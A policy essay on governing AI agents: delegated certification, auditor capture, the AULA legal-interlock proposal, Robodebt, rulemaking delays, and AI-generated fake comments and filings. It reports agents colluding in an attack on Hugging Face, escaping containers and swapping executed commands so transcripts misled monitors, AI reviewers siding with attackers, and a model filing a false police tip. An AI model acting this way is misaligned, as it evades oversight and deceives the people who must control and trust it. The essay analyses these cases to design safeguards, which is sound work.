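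The arrangement saves public money. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work internally would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation had not obviously made flying dangerous either, since only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in the decade before he spoke.

But two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft had crashed abroad, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

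The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and eventually 79 of 91. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. Key FAA staff didn't know about the change, so the FAA had based its view on a weaker system than the one that flew.

Boeing's reviewers were also under pressure. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2016 internal survey. Among the Boeing employees who reviewed designs for the FAA and answered the survey, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

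Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA itself estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed less than five months after the first. The FAA had enough information to act but misjudged how urgent the danger was, much as OpenAI did with its early alerts.

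Congress kept delegation but changed the terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people whom large manufacturers appoint to these units. It also can't delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Separately, in 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own before it delegates more.

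The MCAS change is the most relevant part of this history for AI agents, because developers change agents far more often than Boeing changes aircraft. A delegated approval should name the model, tools and permissions that the reviewer examined, and should expire when any of them changes beyond agreed limits.

### Capture, lenient reviewers and rubber stamps

Even outside reviewers often depend on the companies they review. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, and *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits it ran on. An investigator who relies on a developer's credits could have to stop if the developer withdrew them. The payment doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings, which embarrassed the company.

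SB 813 lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. It also forbids the company from controlling the IVO's conclusions. These rules prevent crude bribery, but they can't stop a company from hiring a different IVO the next year. The Senate committee feared that certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients.

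Domain name disputes offer some evidence of forum shopping. Under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), the trademark owner who complains also chooses which organisation hears the case. Geist (2001), in *Fair.com?*, found that trademark owners won about 82% of cases at one large provider and 83% at the other, but only 63% at a smaller one called eResolution. Trademark owners took few of their cases to eResolution, and it closed that year. Different providers may have received cases of different strength, so the figures don't prove that the popular ones were biased, but they do show that a rational trademark owner would have avoided eResolution. ICANN's rules for the Uniform Rapid Suspension system (URS) later called for rotating examiners to discourage forum shopping.

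Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding a limit on airborne particles, when 59% did. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

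The experiment tested the safeguards as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure twice than the risk from an AI agent. If only three or four bodies are qualified, random assignment works poorly, and suspending one would leave the others with more work than they could do. Even so, the evidence for the Gujarat reforms is much stronger than the evidence for a conflict-of-interest policy that each reviewer writes for itself.

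Independent reviewers can still approve everything out of habit or overwork. A state agency could test them as companies test their own staff, by adding files with known faults to the queue. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted faults in a month, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the agency shouldn't punish anyone on that evidence. After a year at the same rate, the range narrows to about 44% to 56%. One planted file a day would add 20 minutes to the workload of a team of two, which is easy to absorb.

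California and the federal government could both still adopt such measures. California's agency has a year before its criteria are due and could make central assignment or repeat inspections a condition of designation, although it would probably need legislation to pay IVOs from a common fund. The federal programme is further behind, since outsiders can't check its reviewers' accuracy until officials publish at least how many models the reviewers examined, how long they took and how often they asked for changes.

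## Letting software check each action

A specialist who needs 20 minutes per decision is too slow to approve every payment and message an agent sends. People can instead decide on the rules beforehand, as slowly as they like, and have software apply them before each action. A legislature might spend two years setting a limit on what agents may buy, and a program could then check each purchase against that limit in milliseconds. But a mistake in the rule affects every action the software checks until somebody notices it.

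### How the Autonomy Under Law Architecture works

Blycha and colleagues have published a detailed proposal of this kind, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It has many components, but the basic process is as follows.

1. A company enters its agent in an independent public register before the agent starts work. A cryptographic code ties the entry to that particular system.

2. The entry leads to a person or company that answers for the agent in law. The public can see that such a person exists, but only the registrar holds the name.

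3. The company signs a mandate for the agent, rather like a job description, which combines ordinary legal language with code. Companies whose agents deal with each other also sign a contract in this form. Both documents can refer to legislation, which the software looks up in its current version.

4. Before each action, a program called the "legal interlock" confirms that the running agent is the registered one and compares the action with the mandate, the contract and the law they refer to.

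5. The interlock allows the action, denies it, escalates it to a person, or forwards it to the system that holds the agent's full and current legal record.

6. The company can revoke the agent's authority at any time. This also cancels the authority of any agents it has created, and the interlocks of other companies then refuse to deal with them.

Revocation may take a while to reach everyone. A supplier that has lost its connection could keep accepting the agent until its credential expires, so a one-hour credential limits that period to an hour. The company may also have to honour deals made in the meantime, because the common law protects people who reasonably relied on an agent's authority and didn't know it had ended.

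### Following one purchase

Suppose a purchasing agent wants to order 12 laptops for $12,000. Its mandate lets it spend up to $10,000 on an order, and its company's contract with the supplier covers office equipment up to $50,000.

The interlock confirms the agent's identity and finds that the contract permits the order but the mandate does not, so it sends the order to the office manager for approval. She receives the exact details and a record of who gave the agent its authority. If she approves, the interlock lets through only that order. If the supplier raises the price to $12,500 in the meantime, the agent has to ask for approval again.

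The agent then presents its credential to the supplier. The supplier's interlock checks the credential against the register and the order against the shared contract. Each company records the verdict, the time and the version of the terms that its software applied.

Other requests would get different verdicts.

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order $8,000 of laptops | Allow | Within both the mandate and the contract |
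| Send the supplier the home addresses of staff | Deny | The contract doesn't let the agents exchange this data |
| Order $8,000 of laptops under a monthly budget shared with other agents | Forward | The interlock doesn't know what the other agents have spent |

Ordinary access controls would probably miss the problem with the $12,000 order. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, confines an agent to approved files and network addresses, but Blycha and colleagues point out that an order above the agent's limit uses the same approved connection as one below it.

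Escalation still takes people's time. If the interlock escalated 5% of the example fleet's 2,000 hard-to-reverse actions, reviewers would receive 100 a day, or about eight hours of work. AULA would reduce this with a program that learns from past decisions. The program may tighten the agent's limits on its own but must ask a person before loosening them. If reviewers consistently approve a certain kind of order, it can propose allowing all such orders in future. This is sensible if the reviewers were paying attention, but if they were approving by habit, the new rule would permanently allow orders that they had never properly considered.

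### Spending caps and reasonableness

A program can apply a spending cap exactly, because the result depends on a single number. The same order and cap always produce the same result, so anyone with the record can repeat the check.

Exact rules fail when they leave something out. An agent with a cap on each order can still place two orders of $6,000, and a cap on the daily total doesn't prevent it from buying the wrong laptops. Kolt describes an agent that makes an online shop profitable through dubious practices. Blycha and colleagues concede that such an agent could mislead customers about prices while obeying both a spending cap and a list of approved trading partners.

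Standards such as reasonableness and good faith cover such conduct, but nobody can reduce them to a calculation. AULA keeps the standard in words and attaches an exact rule about related conduct. In one example, an agent that buys cinema tickets must act "as a good agent", and the attached rule requires it to ask for instructions five times a day and buy nothing if nobody answers. An agent that follows this rule is allowed to buy tickets even if it picks terrible seats.

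This avoids the impossible task of defining "good" in code, but it doesn't enforce the standard. In a later dispute, the ordinary wording normally prevails over the code, so a company could lose a lawsuit over an action its own software had allowed.

The companies can also have a person or an AI model judge whether an action meets the standard before the agent takes it. A person is slow, and a model may be inconsistent. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites tests in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% depending on the conditions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the agent often writes the request that the checking model reads, and it could learn which wording gets approved.

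Legislation contains both kinds of provision. Researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program in 1986, and France's public finance administration has coded parts of the country's tax law in a language that puts each line of code beside the text it implements. Most such work is still being piloted and concentrates on tax and benefits, where the law is mostly amounts and conditions.

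Even a perfect translation becomes outdated when the law changes. Most official registers don't notify software of amendments, and some publish the new text only after it has taken effect. If a new limit applies from Monday but the register doesn't show it until Wednesday, the example fleet will take about 4,000 hard-to-reverse actions under the old limit.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, applied one wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people. It was meant to identify welfare recipients the government had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme often took a yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights.

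Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was A$26,000, so averaging treated her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She then appeared to owe money even though she had reported her income correctly. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips several years old.

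A Royal Commission found in 2023 that the averaging method was unlawful. A federal judge had earlier put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

Blycha and colleagues cite researchers who blame the scheme's failure on the lack of an auditable layer between the policy and its execution. The scheme also had no channel for escalating doubtful cases and no published criteria for reviewing a decision. Having these would have helped, but the software was doing what officials had designed it to do. If the department had written averaging into an agent's mandate, an interlock could have allowed all of those debts.

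Someone other than the scheme's designers could have caught the error in advance by comparing the rule with the benefits law. A trial on a few hundred closed files with complete payslips would probably have exposed it too. Any rule that software will apply to thousands of people should pass both tests first.

### Agents that follow the law themselves

Some researchers would rather build obedience to the law into the agent, an approach that *Superintelligence and Law* calls "legal alignment". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and three co-authors that agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. Human agents already have this duty. An employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders still breaks the law, which makes it harder for managers to profit from harm by delegating it.

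A law-following agent's training would apply wherever it operates, whereas an interlock works only where someone has installed it. The agent could also use judgement about laws that nobody has turned into code. But laws written for people don't always suit AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get round rules designed to stop people from manipulating markets. Many offences also depend on what a person intended, and it isn't clear how to apply that test to an AI system.

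An agent that knows a limit may still break it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the other agents. OpenAI hadn't built these agents to O'Keefe's specification, so their behaviour didn't test his proposal, but it is still a good reason not to rely on training alone.

An outside check is vulnerable if the agent can tamper with it. Some of the same agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, although all the cases they saw were small tests. An interlock that checked only the displayed command would have approved the wrong command.

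Blycha and colleagues describe the interlock as a plug-in on the agent's side, but add that a company can put it where the agent cannot reach it. That placement should be compulsory for serious actions. A bank, for example, can check a payment on its own computers. Blycha and colleagues consider the interlock and law-following agents complementary, since a law-following agent would leave the interlock with fewer actions to deny. Using both seems better than choosing between them.

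### When the checker resembles the agent

Kolt worries that monitoring agents share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. This problem is most serious when both run on the same model, which was partly the case in the METR and Redwood investigation. It covered about 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens (fragments of words) long, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

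The AI reviewers produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took the investigators some time to find. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. The AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have made the conduct seem too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

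Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, partly because reading about agents working together might have made the model more likely to side with those agents.

AI reviewers are probably best used mainly to find problems. A person can check a passage that a reviewer flags, but nobody reads a transcript that it reports as harmless, so an error or a lie in that report can go unnoticed. People should therefore read a random sample of the transcripts the AI has cleared.

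Adding a second AI reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only ten out of 1,000 harmful actions. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 60 will get through.

AULA lets companies require that the learning program run on a different model from the agent's. It also forbids that program to override an exact rule, so a dishonest program could fail to stop a misleading advertisement but couldn't approve a payment above a fixed cap.

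### Designs without field trials

Nobody has published a field trial of AULA. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare it with existing controls, and they list empirical validation as an open question. They describe some failures as "prevented by construction" but acknowledge that this is only a design claim until they have a formal specification and an account of the attacks the system must withstand. They haven't yet reported how much delay each check adds. They invite governments and companies to discuss the system in commercial confidence, so they have an interest in its adoption.

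*Governing at Machine Speed* proposes a gateway between AI systems and a company's data and software. The gateway would permit, modify, deny or escalate each action, ideally within 100 milliseconds. At that speed, the checks would add at most 20 seconds a day for an agent that takes 200 actions. Modifying actions is useful because the gateway could remove medical details from a message and send the rest. But the 100 milliseconds is a target based on similar network software, and the design has been tested only on paper, against three past incidents.

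The closest experiments that Blycha and colleagues cite tested models giving advice, not agents taking actions. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put a layer of fixed rules around four leading models and tested them for government use in two Australian states. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses. In an earlier study of ten models, a simpler version reduced the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9, which suggests that outside rules can make different models behave more alike.

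However, language models had drafted and audited the earlier study's questions, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino exclude agents from their recommendations. The fixed rules also made the models more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in a source, because the rules presented every approved source as authoritative. Further checks corrected the affected cases.

Even if AULA works as designed, it mainly governs registered agents. Some banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts because they can't verify what the customer authorised, so they may welcome a register. Criminals have no reason to register their agents, and the system can only keep those agents out of places that require registration.

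### Contesting an automated refusal

Suppose a tenant's agent tries to pay her rent on the day it is due, and her bank's software refuses because the landlord has changed accounts. She needs to know that software refused the payment and which company is responsible. She also needs to see the version of the rule the software applied and the facts it used, so she can tell whether to correct a mistaken fact or challenge the rule.

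AULA's records would help with some of this, since an investigator could repeat the check to see whether the software had followed its rules. But repeating Robodebt's calculation would have produced the same false debt. If an AI model had judged whether the payment was reasonable, an investigator repeating the check would reuse the model's recorded opinion without testing whether it was sound.

The evidence may also be incomplete. AULA's standard record doesn't include the agent's message, which the companies can choose to store separately. It includes only a digital fingerprint of the message, which can prove that a copy is genuine but can't recover a lost message. Because the public register hides names and the contracts are private, an outsider such as the landlord might also need a court's help to find out whom to complain to. A law that permits automated refusals should require companies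 to keep the underlying facts and give them to the people affected.

The tenant then needs someone who can overrule the software before the refusal does much damage, which for rent means within hours. If the bank needs longer, it could confirm to the landlord that she tried to pay on time. Likewise, a welfare agency shouldn't collect a disputed debt while it reviews the case.

A successful complaint should also lead to a correction for everyone else affected by the same rule. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member ruled in several cases that Robodebt's averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions, so they helped only the people who had complained. The scheme continued until November 2019. Software that records which rule it applied can quickly list everyone the rule affected. An agency that loses such a case should have to stop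 using the rule against those people while it prepares a correction.

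## Changing rules in time and coping with machine-written filings

A company can load a corrected rule into its software within minutes, but a US agency usually needs years to write one. AI can speed up the writing, but it also lets citizens and paid campaigners send agencies, courts and appeals bodies far more text than their staff can easily read.

### How long a rule takes

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 16 significant rules completed between January 2006 and May 2008. They took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The SEC's rules averaged just over a year, and the FDA's averaged seven years. The sample doesn't represent all agencies, and the start dates are the agencies' estimates.

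Public Citizen, a consumer group that often criticises regulatory delay, found shorter times for rules with large economic effects. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reports the group's averages as 2.4 years overall and 3.8 years for rules finished in 2016. The average was 4.4 years when an agency first published an "advance notice" asking for the public's views, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. The extra notice may not have caused the delay. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that agencies may use it mainly for rules that are already complicated or disputed.

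The comment period takes up little of this time. A typical 60-day period is about 4% of a four-year rulemaking, so halving it would save 2%. Even for a one-year SEC rule, halving it would save only about 8%. The White House can take 90 days to review a significant draft and usually reviews both the proposal and the final version, so its reviews can take 180 days in total, three times as long as the comment period. Most of GAO's 16 rules took at least as long to reach the proposal stage as to go from proposal to final rule.

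Abolishing comments would save more than 60 days, because agencies also have to read and answer them. But the time between proposal and final rule ranged from half a year to nearly five years in GAO's sample, which suggests that priorities, internal reviews and the difficulty of the subject affect the timing more than comments do. An agency that wants to regulate AI agents sooner should look mainly at the work it does before publishing a proposal. For instance, it could collect the technical evidence and draft a rule before an incident forces it to act.

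### Acting first and taking comments later

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip the proposal and the comment period if it finds "good cause" that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency can then issue an interim final rule, and it usually invites comments after the rule takes effect.

A later GAO report with the same title, *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), examined 116 interim final rules with large economic effects that agencies issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of them, or 71%, and GAO did not judge whether the claims were justified. Almost half of the 116 rules were responses to Covid-19, so the period was unusual.

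Agencies asked for comments on 115 of these rules and received some on 109, but they issued final versions of only 52. The other 64, or 55%, were still interim, although some of the newer ones may yet get a final version. When agencies did issue a final rule, they nearly always documented how they had considered the comments. When they don't issue one, commenters may never learn whether anyone read their comments. By the time an agency considers comments, businesses may also have spent money on complying, which makes officials less likely to change the rule.

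An agency can use the same shortcut to postpone a protection. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave larger state and local governments more time to make their websites and apps accessible to disabled people. It appeared on 20 April 2026, four days before the original deadline, and the people who needed those websites could comment only afterwards. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 directed agencies to repeal certain regulations without public comment where the good-cause exception allows it.

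During an attack, an agency could plausibly claim good cause for a rule on AI agents. This would be harder if the agency had known about the problem for two years, because courts are reluctant to accept an emergency that an agency created by waiting.

### The November 2026 rule on AI chips

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim final rule to limit this that took effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The bureau didn't have to show good cause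 for skipping advance comment, since export controls are exempt from the usual comment requirement, but it is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

Data centres that were already providing this access have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. The bureau will have 29 days between the close of comments and that deadline to correct any mistakes.

The rule came late even though the bureau used a quick procedure. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the gap in export controls to January 2009, when the bureau advised that they didn't cover cloud computing. The bureau began its current restrictions on AI chips in October 2022 but left remote access largely open for another four years. Skipping a 60-day comment period saved very little time compared with these delays.

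Officials outside the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen. Comments from people who know the industry are especially valuable when the usual specialists don't write a rule, and it would have been better to have them before the bureau issued this one.

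The November rule also withdraws most of an earlier interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Companies generally had to comply from 15 May 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, comments closed on the same day, so the bureau could not have considered them all before the duties began. The bureau announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but took another 18 months to withdraw it formally. Morrison Foerster notes that companies couldn't be sure in the meantime which parts still applied.

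Interim rules can also need correcting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was an interim rule that followed up another from a year earlier. Six months later, the bureau corrected what Crowell & Moring's *BIS Updates Rules on Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) calls "inadvertent errors" in the 2023 rule and a companion one. Ordinary rules contain mistakes too, but a comment period gives outsiders a chance to find them before anyone has to comply.

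### Deadlines, thresholds and expiry dates

Congress can order an agency to finish a rule by a certain date, but agencies often miss these deadlines. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* cites a GAO finding that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was late with 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act, or 76%. In a broader study that Wu cites, agencies finished 386 days late on average. With that delay, rules due within 90 days under the AI Kill Switch Act would take nearly 16 months. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, called for more than 400 rules within a year, but agencies had written 224 by May 2023.

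Wu doubts that penalties can solve this when an agency lacks staff, and proposes instead that courts review a rule less strictly, or not at all, if the agency finishes it on time. This reward might work, since agencies spend a lot of effort preparing for lawsuits. But Wu accepts that agencies may make worse decisions without judges checking them, and rushed rules on new technology need checking most. The reward would be safer for temporary rules.

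Some rules can be updated just by changing a number. The chip rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. If a later chip is twice as powerful, 380 will reach the limit. A legislature can set the purpose of a threshold and let an agency adjust the number. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if training it took more than a set amount of computing. The European Commission can change that amount, and the European Parliament and member states normally have three months to object.

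Giving officials this power also lets them weaken a rule quietly. Raising a threshold tenfold may exempt most companies while leaving the rest of the rule's wording unchanged. The legislature can limit this by setting a range, such as between half and double the original number, and requiring officials to publish their reasons.

Putting an expiry date on a rule makes it less risky to act quickly. American drug law is a useful model, because chemists can sell a slightly altered drug long before an ordinary ban is ready. The government can ban a dangerous new drug on 30 days' notice, but the ban ends after two years, or three with an extension, unless officials complete the full procedure. A similar limit would have forced agencies to decide what to do with the 64 interim rules that GAO found had no final version.

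A rule with an expiry date may lapse while it is still useful because an agency is too busy to renew it, or a legislature may keep extending it without much thought. Congress extended a 2018 temporary ban on fentanyl-like drugs several times before making it permanent in 2025.

### Technical standards and the EU's moving deadline

A law can require companies to meet a technical standard that an outside body writes, so that engineers can settle the details. This doesn't always keep the law current. For example, US federal regulations adopt a particular edition of a standard, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency changes its rule. Adopting every future edition automatically would be faster, but a private committee could then change people's legal duties without any official agreeing.

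The EU's AI Act shows how late standards can delay a law. The Commission asked European standards bodies to settle the details of the Act's duties for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. The resulting amendments moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others.

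The extra time spares companies from guessing what compliance means. But it also delays the public's protection by 12 to 16 months, and companies that prepared on time gain nothing from it. The delay may even give industry experts on a standards committee a reason to work slowly. A law could avoid these problems with a simple fallback, such as a duty to keep records and allow human intervention, that applies on the original date if the detailed standards aren't ready.

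### Using AI to write rules and read comments

Several US agencies hope that AI will shorten rulemaking. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay from a Harvard law journal, collects examples. The Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to use Google's Gemini to write proposed rules. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds rules to repeal and drafts documents, and the EPA is among the agencies developing software to sort public comments.

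Faster drafting can't remove most of the four years. Suppose staff spend six months of that time writing, and AI cuts the writing to a week. The rule would still take about three and a half years unless the agency also sped up its research, internal reviews and decisions.

A draft also needs to give officials' actual reasons. The essay quotes law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any policy, including one an official chose for other reasons. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules agencies made with AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

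The essay compares a language model to a junior employee, whose work can be useful if a manager reviews it properly, and argues that an agency should generate no more text than its staff can review. It also advises against using a model where checking the answer takes as long as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a model's claim that the rule fits every relevant decision.

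Comment sorting is a difficult case because agencies have to respond to every significant comment, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. To check whether the software missed any, staff might have to read all the comments themselves. The essay suggests testing the software on old rulemakings, where staff have already identified the important comments. This would give an error rate, but it might be too low for newer comments if they are longer or more repetitive.

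Faster drafting does not give the public more time to comment. If an agency triples the number of rules it proposes, a small charity with one lawyer has a third as much time for each. The agency would still follow the comment procedure, but fewer of the people affected would have a real opportunity to object.

### Comments in other people's names

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted on rules to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but more than 20,000 messages opposing these rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" campaign platform. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

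*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, reports that the district's staff contacted a small sample of the senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three said they knew nothing about them.

This is good evidence that some messages were unauthorised, but it can't show how many. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people asked about a letter they never wrote have more reason to reply. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign contacted over half a million people, so about one in 25 would have had to agree. It also isn't clear whether the AI wrote every message or only helped people reword them.

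The effect on the vote is uncertain too. People inside the agency thought the messages almost certainly influenced it. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. The margin was two votes, so any of these might have been decisive.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. An AI software company sent at least 85 comments to the Bay Area's air regulator, and ten of the people named on them said they hadn't authorised them, according to Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026), which relays the San Francisco Chronicle's reporting. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group claimed victory when the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rules. Ohio officials have received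 what appear to be fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* describes similar denials in North Carolina, but the organisation supported the Southern California rules and so has a stake in discrediting the rules' opponents.

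Mass fake comments predate modern AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student who used simple software. Many of those comments had identical or nearly identical wording, which made them easier to detect. A language model can give each message its own wording and personal details at almost no cost.

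In the California cases, people hired a company to run a campaign, and nobody has shown that an AI agent decided to file anything. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia is closer to an agent deciding to file, because Anthropic's model submitted it without anyone asking for a police report.

### Court filings and appeals

AI also causes trouble when people sign legal filings without checking what it wrote. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court cases involving material that AI invented, and he had recorded more than 500 by the end of 2025. The list can't show how common the problem is, because it includes only cases in which a court noticed the invented material.

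Government lawyers make these mistakes too. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four criminal cases. CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny* adds that the prosecutors' AI allegedly fabricated facts. An invented fact in a prosecutor's filing could keep somebody in jail, so four such cases can matter more than thousands of repetitive comments.

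In April 2026, Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals when public bodies refuse to release environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email. The office now takes them only by post or through an online form with a word limit. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal messages in which staff complained that they risked missing the argument in some appeals because of their length.

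The same records are a reason to temper alarm about AI. One official wrote that the office hadn't seen many AI-aided appeals but expected to, and a spokesperson said it had no evidence that automated appeals were a risk. Staff also worried that a compulsory form would exclude people uncomfortable with computers. The office kept the option to appeal by post and offers help to people with disabilities.

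### Matching the response to the problem

AI can make these procedures fairer. A tenant who writes poor English can use it to explain clearly why a rule would harm her, which once might have taken a lawyer. If an agency rejected everything that AI helped to write, it would lose her objection along with the fake ones. Software that claims to detect AI writing also makes mistakes. It is therefore more useful to check a filing for problems than to try to determine whether AI wrote it.

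| Filing | Problem | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant uses AI to write her own objection | None, unless it is very long | A form with a word limit |
| 20,000 people approve similar AI-written messages | Reading time | Grouping by argument |
| A campaign uses someone's name without consent | Deception | Confirmation, and penalties for the sender |
| A lawyer files invented cases or facts | False information, deliberate or not | Checking sources, and court sanctions |

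Grouping comments by argument works well because a federal agency has to answer a significant argument whether one person makes it or 20,000 do. At two minutes each, reading 20,000 comments takes one person 83 working days. If software sorts them into 40 groups of 500 and the person reads ten from each, the reading takes less than two days. But if one comment in a group contains a unique piece of evidence, there is only a 2% chance that it gets read. The software should also pick out comments that don't fit any group, and people should read all of them.

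Elected officials are harder to protect, because they may reasonably care how many constituents oppose a plan. The Southern California board could have asked its staff to report confirmed and unconfirmed messages separately. Asking each sender to click a link would provide basic confirmation, although an agent with access to an email account could click it too. Stricter identity checks would stop more fakes but also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting on an employer. An agency can still consider the argument in an unconfirmed comment, as long as nobody treats the comment as proof of public support.

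Fees discourage mass filing, but they suit appeals better than public comments. The Irish commissioner charges €50 per appeal, so 20,000 automated appeals would cost €1 million. A $5 fee on public comments would do less, because a group with $150,000, the amount Chevron gave in the Bay Area, could pay for 30,000 comments. The fee would mostly deter individuals who get nothing personally from commenting. For appeals, a refund when the appellant wins or raises a serious point would reduce the harm to people with little money.

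Caps on each person's filings limit the heaviest users but may not reduce the total. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. It described the cap as a stopgap response to AI, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. Times Higher Education reported that total submissions rose from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October.

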